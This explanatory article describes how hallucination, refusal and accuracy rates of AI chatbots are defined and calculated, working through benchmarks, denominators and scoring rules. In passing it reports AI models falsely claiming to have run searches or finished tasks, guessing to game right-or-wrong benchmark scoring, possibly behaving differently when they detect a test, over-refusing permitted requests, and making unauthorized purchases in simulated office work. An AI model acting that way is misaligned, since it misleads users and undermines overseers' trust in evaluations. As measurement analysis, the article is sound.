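# Hallucination, refusal and accuracy rates of AI services: how they are measured and what users should be told

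## Hallucination, refusal and accuracy: what the three rates count

Generative AI services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes give false answers. They also sometimes give no answer, either because the model lacks the information or because a rule forbids the request. The companies that run these services report how often each happens, and how often the service is right, as a hallucination rate, a refusal rate and an accuracy rate. These rates appear in launch announcements and in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and known limits. Companies can also use the rates in decisions that users never see, such as whether a new version is fit to release.

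A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its claimed source. American officials prefer the word "confabulation". The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the problem to the way language models produce text, which is by repeatedly predicting the next word from statistical patterns in their training text. The result often sounds equally confident whether or not it is accurate. NIST warns that a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

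Language models have trouble predicting facts that follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that spelling follows patterns, so models rarely get it wrong, but a pet's birthday follows none. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, the chatbot gave three different titles, all of them wrong.

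### The model and the service around it

A model is only the component that takes text and produces a continuation of it. People usually use it as part of a service, which also includes the provider's standing instructions for every conversation (the system prompt), a search tool that fetches web pages, filters that block some requests and replies, perhaps a memory of earlier chats, and the app or web page itself.

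An AI service may also contain more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower one for harder problems, and a router that picks between them. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions took over. Two people asking the same question could therefore get answers from different models without knowing it.

These layers can change the score. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat page that ordinary users see and through the API, which software developers use to send requests directly to a model. They tested seven systems on nine sets of questions and ran every question five times. API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and on one test of common-sense reasoning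 GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the chat page than through the API. Rankings could also reverse. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the chat page (90.8% to 93.9%).

The cause of the gap between API and chat-page scores is less clear. Wang and colleagues had turned off web search and other tools, or in Gemini's case had asked the model not to search, so search is an unlikely cause. Adding system prompts that circulate online to the API requests barely changed the average absolute gap, which went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The team could not confirm that each provider runs exactly the same model behind both routes, so different models may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, an API score is weak evidence of how the chat page performs.

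The layers around a model can also make a service better than the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated office work, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or data leaks, 18.8% of the time. The rate fell to 8.0% when testers added a written policy, which users get by default, telling the model when to stop and ask for approval. For the newer Astra, the same policy lowered the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These rates count unintended actions rather than factual errors, but they show how much a rate can depend on what surrounds the model. OpenAI deliberately runs its main tests of harmful requests without the service's safeguards, to see how the model behaves by itself, whereas ChatGPT users get the model with the safeguards on.

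### Benchmarks and production traffic

A grader, which can be a person or a model, marks each answer as right, wrong or a refusal. Short answers are fairly easy to mark. Wang and colleagues used pattern-matching rules backed by a small language model for multiple-choice and numeric questions, and the language model alone for free-form answers. When they reviewed 1,280 items by hand, they agreed with the automated marking 98.7% of the time.

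Longer replies are harder to grade because a single biography can contain dozens of claims, or individually checkable statements. For some of its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI had a model list the claims in a reply, look them up on the web in batches of ten, and mark each as true, false or unsure. On prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that an automated grader and human checkers agreed on 75% of claims. Its staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

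The other choice is which requests to grade. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. It is easy to repeat and lets people compare models, but the result depends heavily on the questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives "hallucination rates" from two benchmarks. In one, models summarize news articles, and the top 15 score between 1.8% and 5.4%. In the other, models answer 6,000 knowledge questions in fields such as law and health, and the rates for 26 models range from 22% to 94%. Stanford HAI cautions that the two scales are not directly comparable. It also found that almost all leading developers publish results on shared capability tests, but few do so on shared factuality tests.

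Production traffic is the requests that real users send to a service, including vague questions, follow-ups, typing errors and topics that no test author thought of. In the NIST publication *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue that tests before release cannot replace measurements of this traffic, because those tests mostly take place in controlled settings and a model can give different replies to the same input. Another concern is that some models can detect a test and may behave differently during one. Rao and colleagues therefore want providers to keep measuring after release, though they describe the methods as immature.

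OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives two very different figures that could each be quoted as the model's hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the questions wrongly without web access. On prompts meant to represent ChatGPT conversations, with search on, 4.5% of its claims were wrong. The tests used different questions, only the second allowed search, and the first counted whole answers while the second counted individual claims. Readers cannot tell from these figures alone how much each difference matters. The chart that reports the 4.5% figure is titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, but the accompanying text describes a test on representative prompts, not on the replies that users actually received.

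Rates measured on a benchmark and in live traffic can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts as deception any reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, including made-up facts and citations. In one test, the company removed the images from questions about images and demanded answers in a strict format. GPT-5.1 Thinking failed 34.3% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, failed 88.8% of the time. Yet in traffic from trials before release, the deception rate fell from 7.7% to 1.6% between the same two models. The strict format explains part of the bad test result, since an instruction to reply with only a whole number leaves no room to mention a missing picture. But the newer model still failed 54% of the time with looser instructions. Requests that expose this weakness evidently made up too little of the traffic to raise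 its overall rate.

In a pilot study, NIST (2025) tested three applications with a short list of fixed prompts and with human testers who used them realistically. Annotators scored the conversations for risk on a scale that runs to 10. Averaged over the five questions that annotators answered for both kinds of test, the travel planner scored higher with human testers (2.1) than on the fixed prompts (0.7), while the meal planner scored lower (2.8 compared with 6.3). The exact values deserve little weight because there were so few prompts.

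Error rates measured on real conversations may not reflect ordinary use if the conversations were chosen for being difficult. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. This is a sensible way to check whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but OpenAI says the resulting error rates should be much higher than those in production. An estimate for the whole service needs requests that represent its ordinary traffic.

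### What can happen to a request

OpenAI divides replies to questions with a single right answer into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. An abstention gives no answer because the model lacks the knowledge or confidence to give one. Services in use also produce refusals, which decline a request because a rule or safeguard forbids it. Abstentions and refusals can be worded much alike ("I can't help with that"), but more knowledge might resolve only the abstentions.

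Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the request. NIST uses the term "guardrail" for a rule about what an application may share, and counts a guardrail as violated when the application releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that the service should have answered, and a missed refusal is compliance with one it should have refused.

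In a hypothetical example, the provider of a general assistant samples 1,000 requests from production traffic and grades the response to each. The assistant should answer 950 of them and refuse the other 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each of the 950 has exactly one checkable answer.

| What the service did | Requests that deserve an answer | Requests it should refuse |
|---|---:|---:|
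| Gave the right answer | 800 | – |
| Gave a wrong answer | 60 | – |
| Abstained | 70 | – |
| Refused | 20 (over-refusals) | 45 |
| Complied | – | 5 (missed refusals) |
| **Total** | **950** | **50** |

Now suppose the provider responds to the 60 wrong answers by replacing the service with one that refuses everything. This eliminates both the wrong answers and the five missed refusals, making the new service perfect by those two measures, but it also leaves 950 people without help. A provider that tracked only its hallucination rate would consider this a success, so it also needs to know how often the service declines and how often it is right.

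Accuracy on its own misleads in a different way. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini model got 24% of the questions right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so a ranking by right answers puts the older model slightly ahead. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. OpenAI blames scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know". A model that guesses at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, and over thousands of questions the lucky guesses add up. (Providers also calculate accuracy by more than one formula, depending on what they do with the abstentions.)

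The total number of refusals can also mislead. The invented service refused 65 requests, 45 correctly and 20 wrongly. That total would fall to 45 whether the provider eliminated all the over-refusals or the service began complying with 20 of the requests it should refuse.

After completing the table, the provider must still decide whether a page of sound advice with one wrong date belongs among the 60 wrong answers, since real replies seldom contain just one answer. It must also work out how uncertain the rates are, because it has checked only 1,000 requests out of perhaps millions, using a grader that makes mistakes. The acceptable number of errors depends on the subject, since sixty wrong answers about drug doses could put someone in hospital, while the same number about old films would be a nuisance. Users will know none of this unless the provider tells them in words or figures they can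 use.

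## What counts as a hallucination, and in what unit

Researchers first used the word "hallucination" for machine translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes how its meaning then spread. People working on automatic summaries applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once chatbots were answering questions without a source document, it came to mean any fluent statement that was factually wrong. All of these meanings are still in use, so two hallucination rates may differ simply because they are based on different definitions.

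### Four things called hallucination

The most familiar kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. A grader needs a reliable record of the facts to catch this error.

A statement may also lack support in a document the user supplied. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary says they rejected it. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination, because the summary contradicts its source. If the summary had added a price that the article never mentions, many would call that an extrinsic hallucination, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it, even if the price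 is correct. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) counts any departure from the source as a "faithfulness" hallucination, whether or not it is true.

Sometimes the model invents a source. OpenAI also asked DeepSeek's chatbot its question about Kalai's dissertation, and the chatbot named "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", written at Harvard in 2005. The real dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Invented sources should be counted separately because the statements they support may be true. A grader who checks only the statement will then pass the reply, and the user will discover the problem when they look for the source.

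The remaining kind is a false report of an action, in which the model tells the user that it ran the tests, searched the web or finished the job when it did not. OpenAI reports these under "deception" rather than "hallucinations". In one of its tests for GPT-5, the browsing tool did not work, and the older model o3 gave deceptive replies 61% of the time, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. A grader needs the service's own logs to catch such errors, since no reference work records whether a program ran. Ordinary fact-checking can miss them. For example, when OpenAI tests factual accuracy without web access, it tells its grader to ignore statements such as "I'm not finding" a topic, even though the model could not search.

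### Competing definitions

Liu and colleagues try to fit all these uses into one definition. They argue that anyone who measures hallucination has to choose what counts as the truth (the "reference world"), how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. The grader then splits the reply into claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The reply contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false under those choices, but unknown claims do not count.

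Whether a reply counts as a hallucination can depend on which source the evaluator checks it against. Suppose a user supplies a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This is a hallucination if the evaluator checks it against the passage, but correct if the evaluator checks it against the real world.

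*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on chess, grid puzzles and computer terminals, where the correct state is always on record, so any claim about it can be checked. The best models were almost perfect at reporting what they could observe directly, but still made mistakes about what they had seen earlier and what an action would lead to. A general assistant has no complete record of the world to be checked against, so its provider has to pick a reference, such as the web on the day of grading, and state which one it picked.

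*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or the user's input. It treats errors about the world as a separate problem, "factuality", because judging them requires an outside authority, and authorities can be disputed. It also redefines "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, so readers who see the term elsewhere should check which definition is meant.

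OpenAI's use of "hallucination" is closer to the everyday one. Its researchers call hallucinations "plausible falsehoods". For GPT-5, the company defined the hallucination rate as the percentage of factual claims that contain minor or major errors.

The broadest definition comes from Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM (2025), which described hallucinations in a decision on DeepSeek as cases where a model's output contains inaccurate, misleading or invented information. The word "misleading" covers replies in which every statement is true. For example, if a chatbot lists a medicine's benefits but leaves out its recall, a fact-checker working claim by claim would find no error. This definition suits consumer protection, which is concerned with the impression a customer is left with, but it is hard to use for measuring a rate because graders must judge what a reply should have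 included. DeepSeek promised to reduce "search", "rewriting", "legal" and "behavioral" hallucinations, a list that mixes subjects with causes.

The previous section's definition of a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, is the most practical for figures meant for users. It covers all four kinds and can be applied without knowing what happened inside the model. Liu and colleagues would object to ignoring the cause, because they want to reserve the word for mistaken pictures of the world, such as trying to click a Submit button that isn't on the page. They would exclude bad planning and bluffing that training has rewarded. This distinction helps engineers choose a fix, but a grader usually sees only the reply, and Liu and colleagues' own formal test checks only whether the reply's claims are false.

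### Hard cases

Suppose a user uploads a company report that overstates last year's sales and asks for a summary. If the summary attributes the figure to the report, it describes the report accurately and contains no hallucination, even though anyone who relies on the figure will be misinformed. If the service instead found the report through its own search and gave the figure as plain fact, the figure would count as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Although the Olympics did take place in Paris, the answer is wrong because the user asked what the document says.

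Definitions disagree more sharply about outdated facts. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. Bang and colleagues do not call this a hallucination, because the answer matches the training data. They also point out that the remedies differ, since teaching a model to abstain reduces invention, whereas outdated knowledge requires newer information. Developers therefore have good reason to count the two kinds of error separately, but a rate meant for users should include both, because users get a wrong answer either way. Outsiders also rarely know what a model's training data contained. Even Bang and colleagues had to assume that most advanced models had trained on Wikipedia.

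A user's question can contain a false premise. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model praises its unique collections. The user introduced the falsehood, but the model confirmed it and added details, so the reply is a hallucination. The case is harder to classify when a user writes that Sydney is Australia's capital and asks for its population. A reply that gives the right population for Sydney and ignores the mistake contains no false statement, though it might still count as misleading under AGCM's definition. Anthropic tests resistance to false premises as a separate measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

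Nobody can mark a forecast as true or false when the model makes it. Liu and colleagues label it "unknown" and do not count it, though a grader can still check the statements about the present that support it, such as what the latest polls show. Forecasts with a probability attached ("70% likely") can be tested only as a group, by checking whether about 70% of them come true.

"It was Murakami" and "it may have been Murakami, but I'm not sure" are different claims even when Murakami is the wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues warn graders not to treat them as the same. Under a similar OpenAI rule, evidence against a claim counts only if it also contradicts the reply as the model phrased it. Taken literally, this rule would let a service cut its hallucination rate by putting "probably" in every sentence. A provider can guard against that by counting hedged errors separately. A standing notice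 at the bottom of the page that answers may be wrong should not count as a hedge, because users can't tell from it which statement to doubt.

Invented dialogue is a hallucination if a user asks what Napoleon said at Waterloo, but not if the user asks for a fictional scene between Napoleon and his cook. OpenAI tells the model that lists claims to skip anything imaginative, such as a story or poem.

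### Claims, responses and conversations

Once a provider has decided what counts as an error, it needs a unit to divide the errors by. The smallest unit is the claim. In OpenAI's instructions to its grader, a two-sentence reply about Barack Obama contains six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served from 2009 to 2017. If the reply had said his presidency began in 2008, the error rate would be 1 in 6 by claim, 1 in 2 by sentence and 1 in 1 by response.

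The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and the response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. Suppose each claim has the same probability p of being wrong, and that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. A claim is then right with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in a response are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The response-level rate is whatever remains:

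**response-level rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

At p = 1%, a response with 7 claims has a 6.8% chance of containing an error. With 30 claims, the chance is 26%.

The invented assistant from the previous section attempted 860 answers to legitimate requests and got 60 wrong, which is 7.0%. That calculation is based on one checkable answer per reply. Suppose instead that each reply contains seven claims and that each of the 60 wrong replies contains exactly one wrong claim. Then 60 of the 6,020 claims are wrong, and the provider could truthfully advertise an error rate of either 7.0% per reply or 1.0% per claim.

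Real errors tend to cluster. A model that has confused two people with the same name will get the birthplace, employer and prizes wrong together. If the assistant's 60 wrong claims were grouped three to a reply, only 20 replies (2.3%) would contain errors, while the claim-level rate would still be 1.0%. When every reply has n claims, the response-level rate can range from the claim-level rate, if every claim in the bad replies is wrong, to n times that rate, if no reply has more than one error. The formula's result lies between these limits.

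OpenAI published enough figures for four models to try the formula on real data. In the table below, the column for independent errors is calculated from OpenAI's other figures, with the total claims per response estimated from the number of correct claims.

| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent | Responses with a major error, as reported |
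|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |

Clustering only partly explains why the reported rates are far below the calculated ones. OpenAI counted minor and major errors in the claim column but only major errors in the response column. Replies also vary in length, which somewhat lowers the response-level rate for a given average. The published numbers are not enough to separate these effects, but the effects do explain why the claim-level and response-level rates for gpt-5-thinking are almost equal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* says that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims.

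OpenAI has also changed what its response-level rate includes. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 it counted responses with at least one major error, but for GPT-6 Astra it counts responses with any error, so the Astra rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The prompts also differ between system cards.

The choice of unit can decide whether a new model looks much better or hardly better at all. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, while its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. (Like the GPT-6 Astra test, this one used conversations that users had flagged.)

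The 23% figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a higher share could not rise by 23% without passing 100%. That is possible for conversations selected because earlier models had made errors in them. OpenAI may instead have meant that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. In that case, the formula shows that a modest increase in response length can offset most of the improvement. With seven claims per response and a 1% error rate per claim, 6.8% of responses contain an error. If the error rate falls to 0.77% but responses grow to about 8.8 claims on average, the share with an error falls only to 6.6%.

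Which rate matters depends on how people use the reply. Someone who wants a single date from a long answer faces roughly the claim-level risk, while someone who pastes the whole answer into a board report faces the response-level risk. Longer answers increase the response-level risk even as the model improves. A provider can also make either rate look better by changing the length of its replies. Adding seven obvious truths to a seven-claim reply halves the claim-level rate without correcting any errors, and trimming replies lowers the response-level rate but removes useful detail. OpenAI limits padding by counting only claims relevant to the prompt and counting repeated claims once. The simplest check is to publish both rates along with the average number of claims per response.

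A conversation is a larger unit than a reply. Five replies of seven claims each make 35 claims, and at a 1% error rate the formula gives a 30% chance of at least one error. Independence is an even worse assumption here, because models build on what they have already written. OpenAI lists this "snowballing" among the causes of hallucination that other researchers have identified. If a travel assistant gets a visa rule wrong in its first reply and plans the trip around it in the next four, the result may count as a dozen wrong claims but only one bad conversation. The provider also has to decide whether a conversation still counts as bad if the model corrects itself before the user acts.

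### How bad is the error?

Under all of these rates, a misspelled street name and a drug dose ten times too high each count as one error. OpenAI's division of errors into minor and major is the simplest remedy, but its discussion of the GPT-5 results defines neither term. Any definition would be hard to apply, because the harm depends on the user as well as the statement, and the grader may not know which kind of user asked. A date that is off by one day is trivial in an account of a film premiere, but it can lose someone a case if it is the deadline for an appeal.

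A finer scale would weight each error by the harm it could do. OpenAI's researchers concede that penalties based on real-world harm might be ideal for scoring tests, but they call them impractical because the right penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users. The choice of weights can also change which model scores better. Suppose that 50 of the invented assistant's 60 wrong answers are minor and 10 are major, and that an updated version makes only 45 errors, 30 of them minor and 15 major. If a major error counts for twice as much as a minor one, the update is better, with a score of 60 against 70. If it counts for ten times as much, the update is worse, with 180 against 150. The two versions tie at a weight of four, and the provider cannot determine by measurement whether the correct weight is above or below that. A hospital and a film site would reasonably choose different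 weights, and each can apply its own if the provider publishes the minor and major counts separately.

Besides counting errors of any kind, OpenAI now checks whether GPT-6 Astra repeats the specific mistake that a user flagged in an earlier model's reply. This check covers only errors that users noticed and chose to report, so it misses the ones they believed.

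## Accuracy when a model may decline to answer

The invented assistant gave no answer to 90 of the 950 requests it should have answered, abstaining on 70 and wrongly refusing 20. The provider must decide whether to count those 90. The assistant's accuracy is 84.2% if the provider divides the 800 right answers by all 950 requests, and 93.0% if it divides them by the 860 requests the assistant answered. The 60 wrong answers give three different hallucination rates.

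| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Accuracy, all answerable requests | 800 / 950 | 84.2% | How often does a request get a right answer? |
| Accuracy, attempted answers | 800 / 860 | 93.0% | When the assistant answers, how often is it right? |
| Hallucination rate, all answerable requests | 60 / 950 | 6.3% | How often does a request get a wrong answer? |
| Hallucination rate, attempted answers | 60 / 860 | 7.0% | When the assistant answers, how often is it wrong? |
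| Hallucination rate, non-correct responses | 60 / 150 | 40.0% | When the assistant fails to give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one? |

Someone choosing between assistants may care most about the 84.2%, since an assistant that often declines is of little use. Once the assistant has given an answer, the chance that it is wrong is 7.0%. The 40% rate covers only questions the assistant did not answer correctly, so a user who took it to mean that 4 in 10 answers are wrong would overestimate the risk nearly sixfold.

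The 40% rate can also rise when the service improves. Suppose the provider adds a reference library, and the assistant now correctly answers 50 of the 70 requests on which it used to abstain. It makes no new errors, and its accuracy over all requests rises to 89.5%. But non-correct responses fall from 150 to 100, so the same 60 errors now give a hallucination rate of 60%.

A provider that wants to measure knowledge alone could leave out the 20 over-refusals, because they come from rules rather than a lack of knowledge. Accuracy would then be 86.0% (800/930), and the hallucination rate among non-correct responses would be 46% (60/130).

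### The same arithmetic on SimpleQA

In August 2025 OpenAI published SimpleQA results for seven models, tested without web access. Newer models have since replaced them, but the results show how much the choice of denominator matters. OpenAI gave an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for each model without stating what it had divided the wrong answers by. It has also published abstention rates for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, and each model's three rates add up to 100%, so the figures must be shares of the full question set. The last three columns below are calculated from the published figures.

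| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of non-correct responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

The gpt-5-thinking model has by far the highest accuracy, and its attempted answers are the least likely to be wrong. It ranks third on wrong answers as a share of all questions, and also third, at 89%, on wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly. The mini model ranks first on both of these measures because it left half the questions unanswered.

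The nano model answered 11% of questions correctly, and when it attempted an answer, it was wrong about as often as o4-mini. But its hallucination rate among non-correct responses was about a third of o4-mini's. A buyer who saw only that rate might prefer nano to gpt-5-thinking, which answered five times as many questions correctly.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed to measure both models' factual knowledge and how often they guess. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tool and are instructed that saying they do not know is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each reply as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). In one question,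 for example, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

The company reports three numbers:

**accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)**

**hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)**

**net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)**

The net score, called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it never answers.

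The grading rules affect these numbers. In one example from the grader's instructions, the model replies that it does not know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that the proposer "could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as not attempted. Refusals also count as not attempted, so a model with stricter safety rules may get a lower hallucination rate without being better at recognizing what it does not know.

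Jackson and colleagues also made the questions hard on purpose. They used GPT-5 to write them from authoritative sources, aimed for questions only an expert could answer, and tested them on leading models to make sure they were difficult enough. The resulting rates are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. All the questions are in English, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that having GPT-5 write them may favor OpenAI's models.

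When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39% but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly (81% of the remaining 61%), for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but guessed less and had the best net score, 4.8. Larger models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

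A newer pair of models shows how high accuracy and a high hallucination rate go together. On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had yet measured, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had 65.4% and 63.6%. The formulas turn those percentages into counts per 1,000 questions:

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
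|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 672 | 654 |
| Wrong | 238 | 220 |
| Partly right or no answer | 90 | 126 |
| **Hallucination rate** | **72.6%** | **63.6%** |
| **Net score** | **43.4** | **43.4** |

Fable 5.1 gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so the net score did not change. Its hallucination rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of non-correct responses, rose by nine points because there were more errors and fewer non-correct responses. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and about a quarter of those answers (238 of 934) were wrong, although a "72.6% hallucination rate" might suggest that three-quarters were.

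Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between those two figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Dividing by the 21% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, or between 51% and 63% once rounding is allowed for. The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belongs to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A small model called LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, 8%, ahead of nearly every large model. (The Fable result includes a fallback, which passes requests that trigger a safety rule to a different Claude model.)

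Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of a model's overall score, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This gives developers a reason to reduce guessing, but the formula has the same flaw as the invented assistant's 40% rate. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 10 of every 1,000 benchmark questions, all of which it currently leaves unanswered, its accuracy would rise by one point, adding 0.10 to its overall score. But its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14, so its overall score would fall even though it knew more. The net score does not have this problem, since each additional right answer raises it.

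### The argument that scoring rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains why models guess so much in the first place. Its argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. After learning from text, a model is still unsure of many facts.
2. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks.
3. Most influential benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
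4. Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right is worth more on average than an abstention.
5. Tuning for benchmarks therefore favors models that guess.

The uncertainty would remain even if every sentence in the training text were true. The researchers show this by comparing writing true statements with the apparently easier task of sorting statements into true and false. They count a statement as sorted "true" if the language model assigns it a high enough probability, and they test this sorting on an equal mix of true statements and random errors. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus two corrections. One correction is small when a question has many more possible wrong answers than right ones, as with the 364 wrong dates for a birthday. The other is small when the model is well calibrated, which is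 explained below.

Facts that follow no pattern are hard to sort into true and false, so they are hard to write correctly. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result that did not allow for user prompts or for "I don't know" as an answer.

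OpenAI's researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a grading model scores replies from 1 to 10, but the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a passable reply containing a hallucination.

When a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model scores higher on average by guessing. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while declining to answer has no chance. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of them right and scores 76, although it has given users 24 wrong answers and the first model has given none.

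The conclusion is less secure than these premises. The researchers prove that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker, but they do not measure how far benchmark scores have shaped real models. They reprint charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred replies) and matched it less closely afterwards. This fits their argument but could have another cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing, but also blames training rewards that favor long and confident replies over accurate ones, which changing the benchmarks would not fix.

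The SimpleQA results also show that a developer can train a model to abstain even though the benchmarks still reward guessing, which may discourage abstention. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to abstain, giving up two points of accuracy compared with o4-mini.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Researchers at OpenAI propose that benchmarks subtract points for errors and give the model the scoring rule in advance. Each question would include a confidence threshold t, such as 75%. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

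This penalty makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. With probability p of being right, the average score for answering is p minus the penalty multiplied by the probability of being wrong. Answering beats abstaining when that average is above zero:

**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0**

Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives

**p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0**

and the left side simplifies to p − t, so the condition is

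**p > t**

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The paper prints 2 points for the 75% threshold, but that penalty matches a threshold of about 67%. With the correct penalty of 3 points, a model that is 70% confident would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% confident would average +0.2 points, so it should answer. A threshold of zero gives the usual right-or-wrong scoring.

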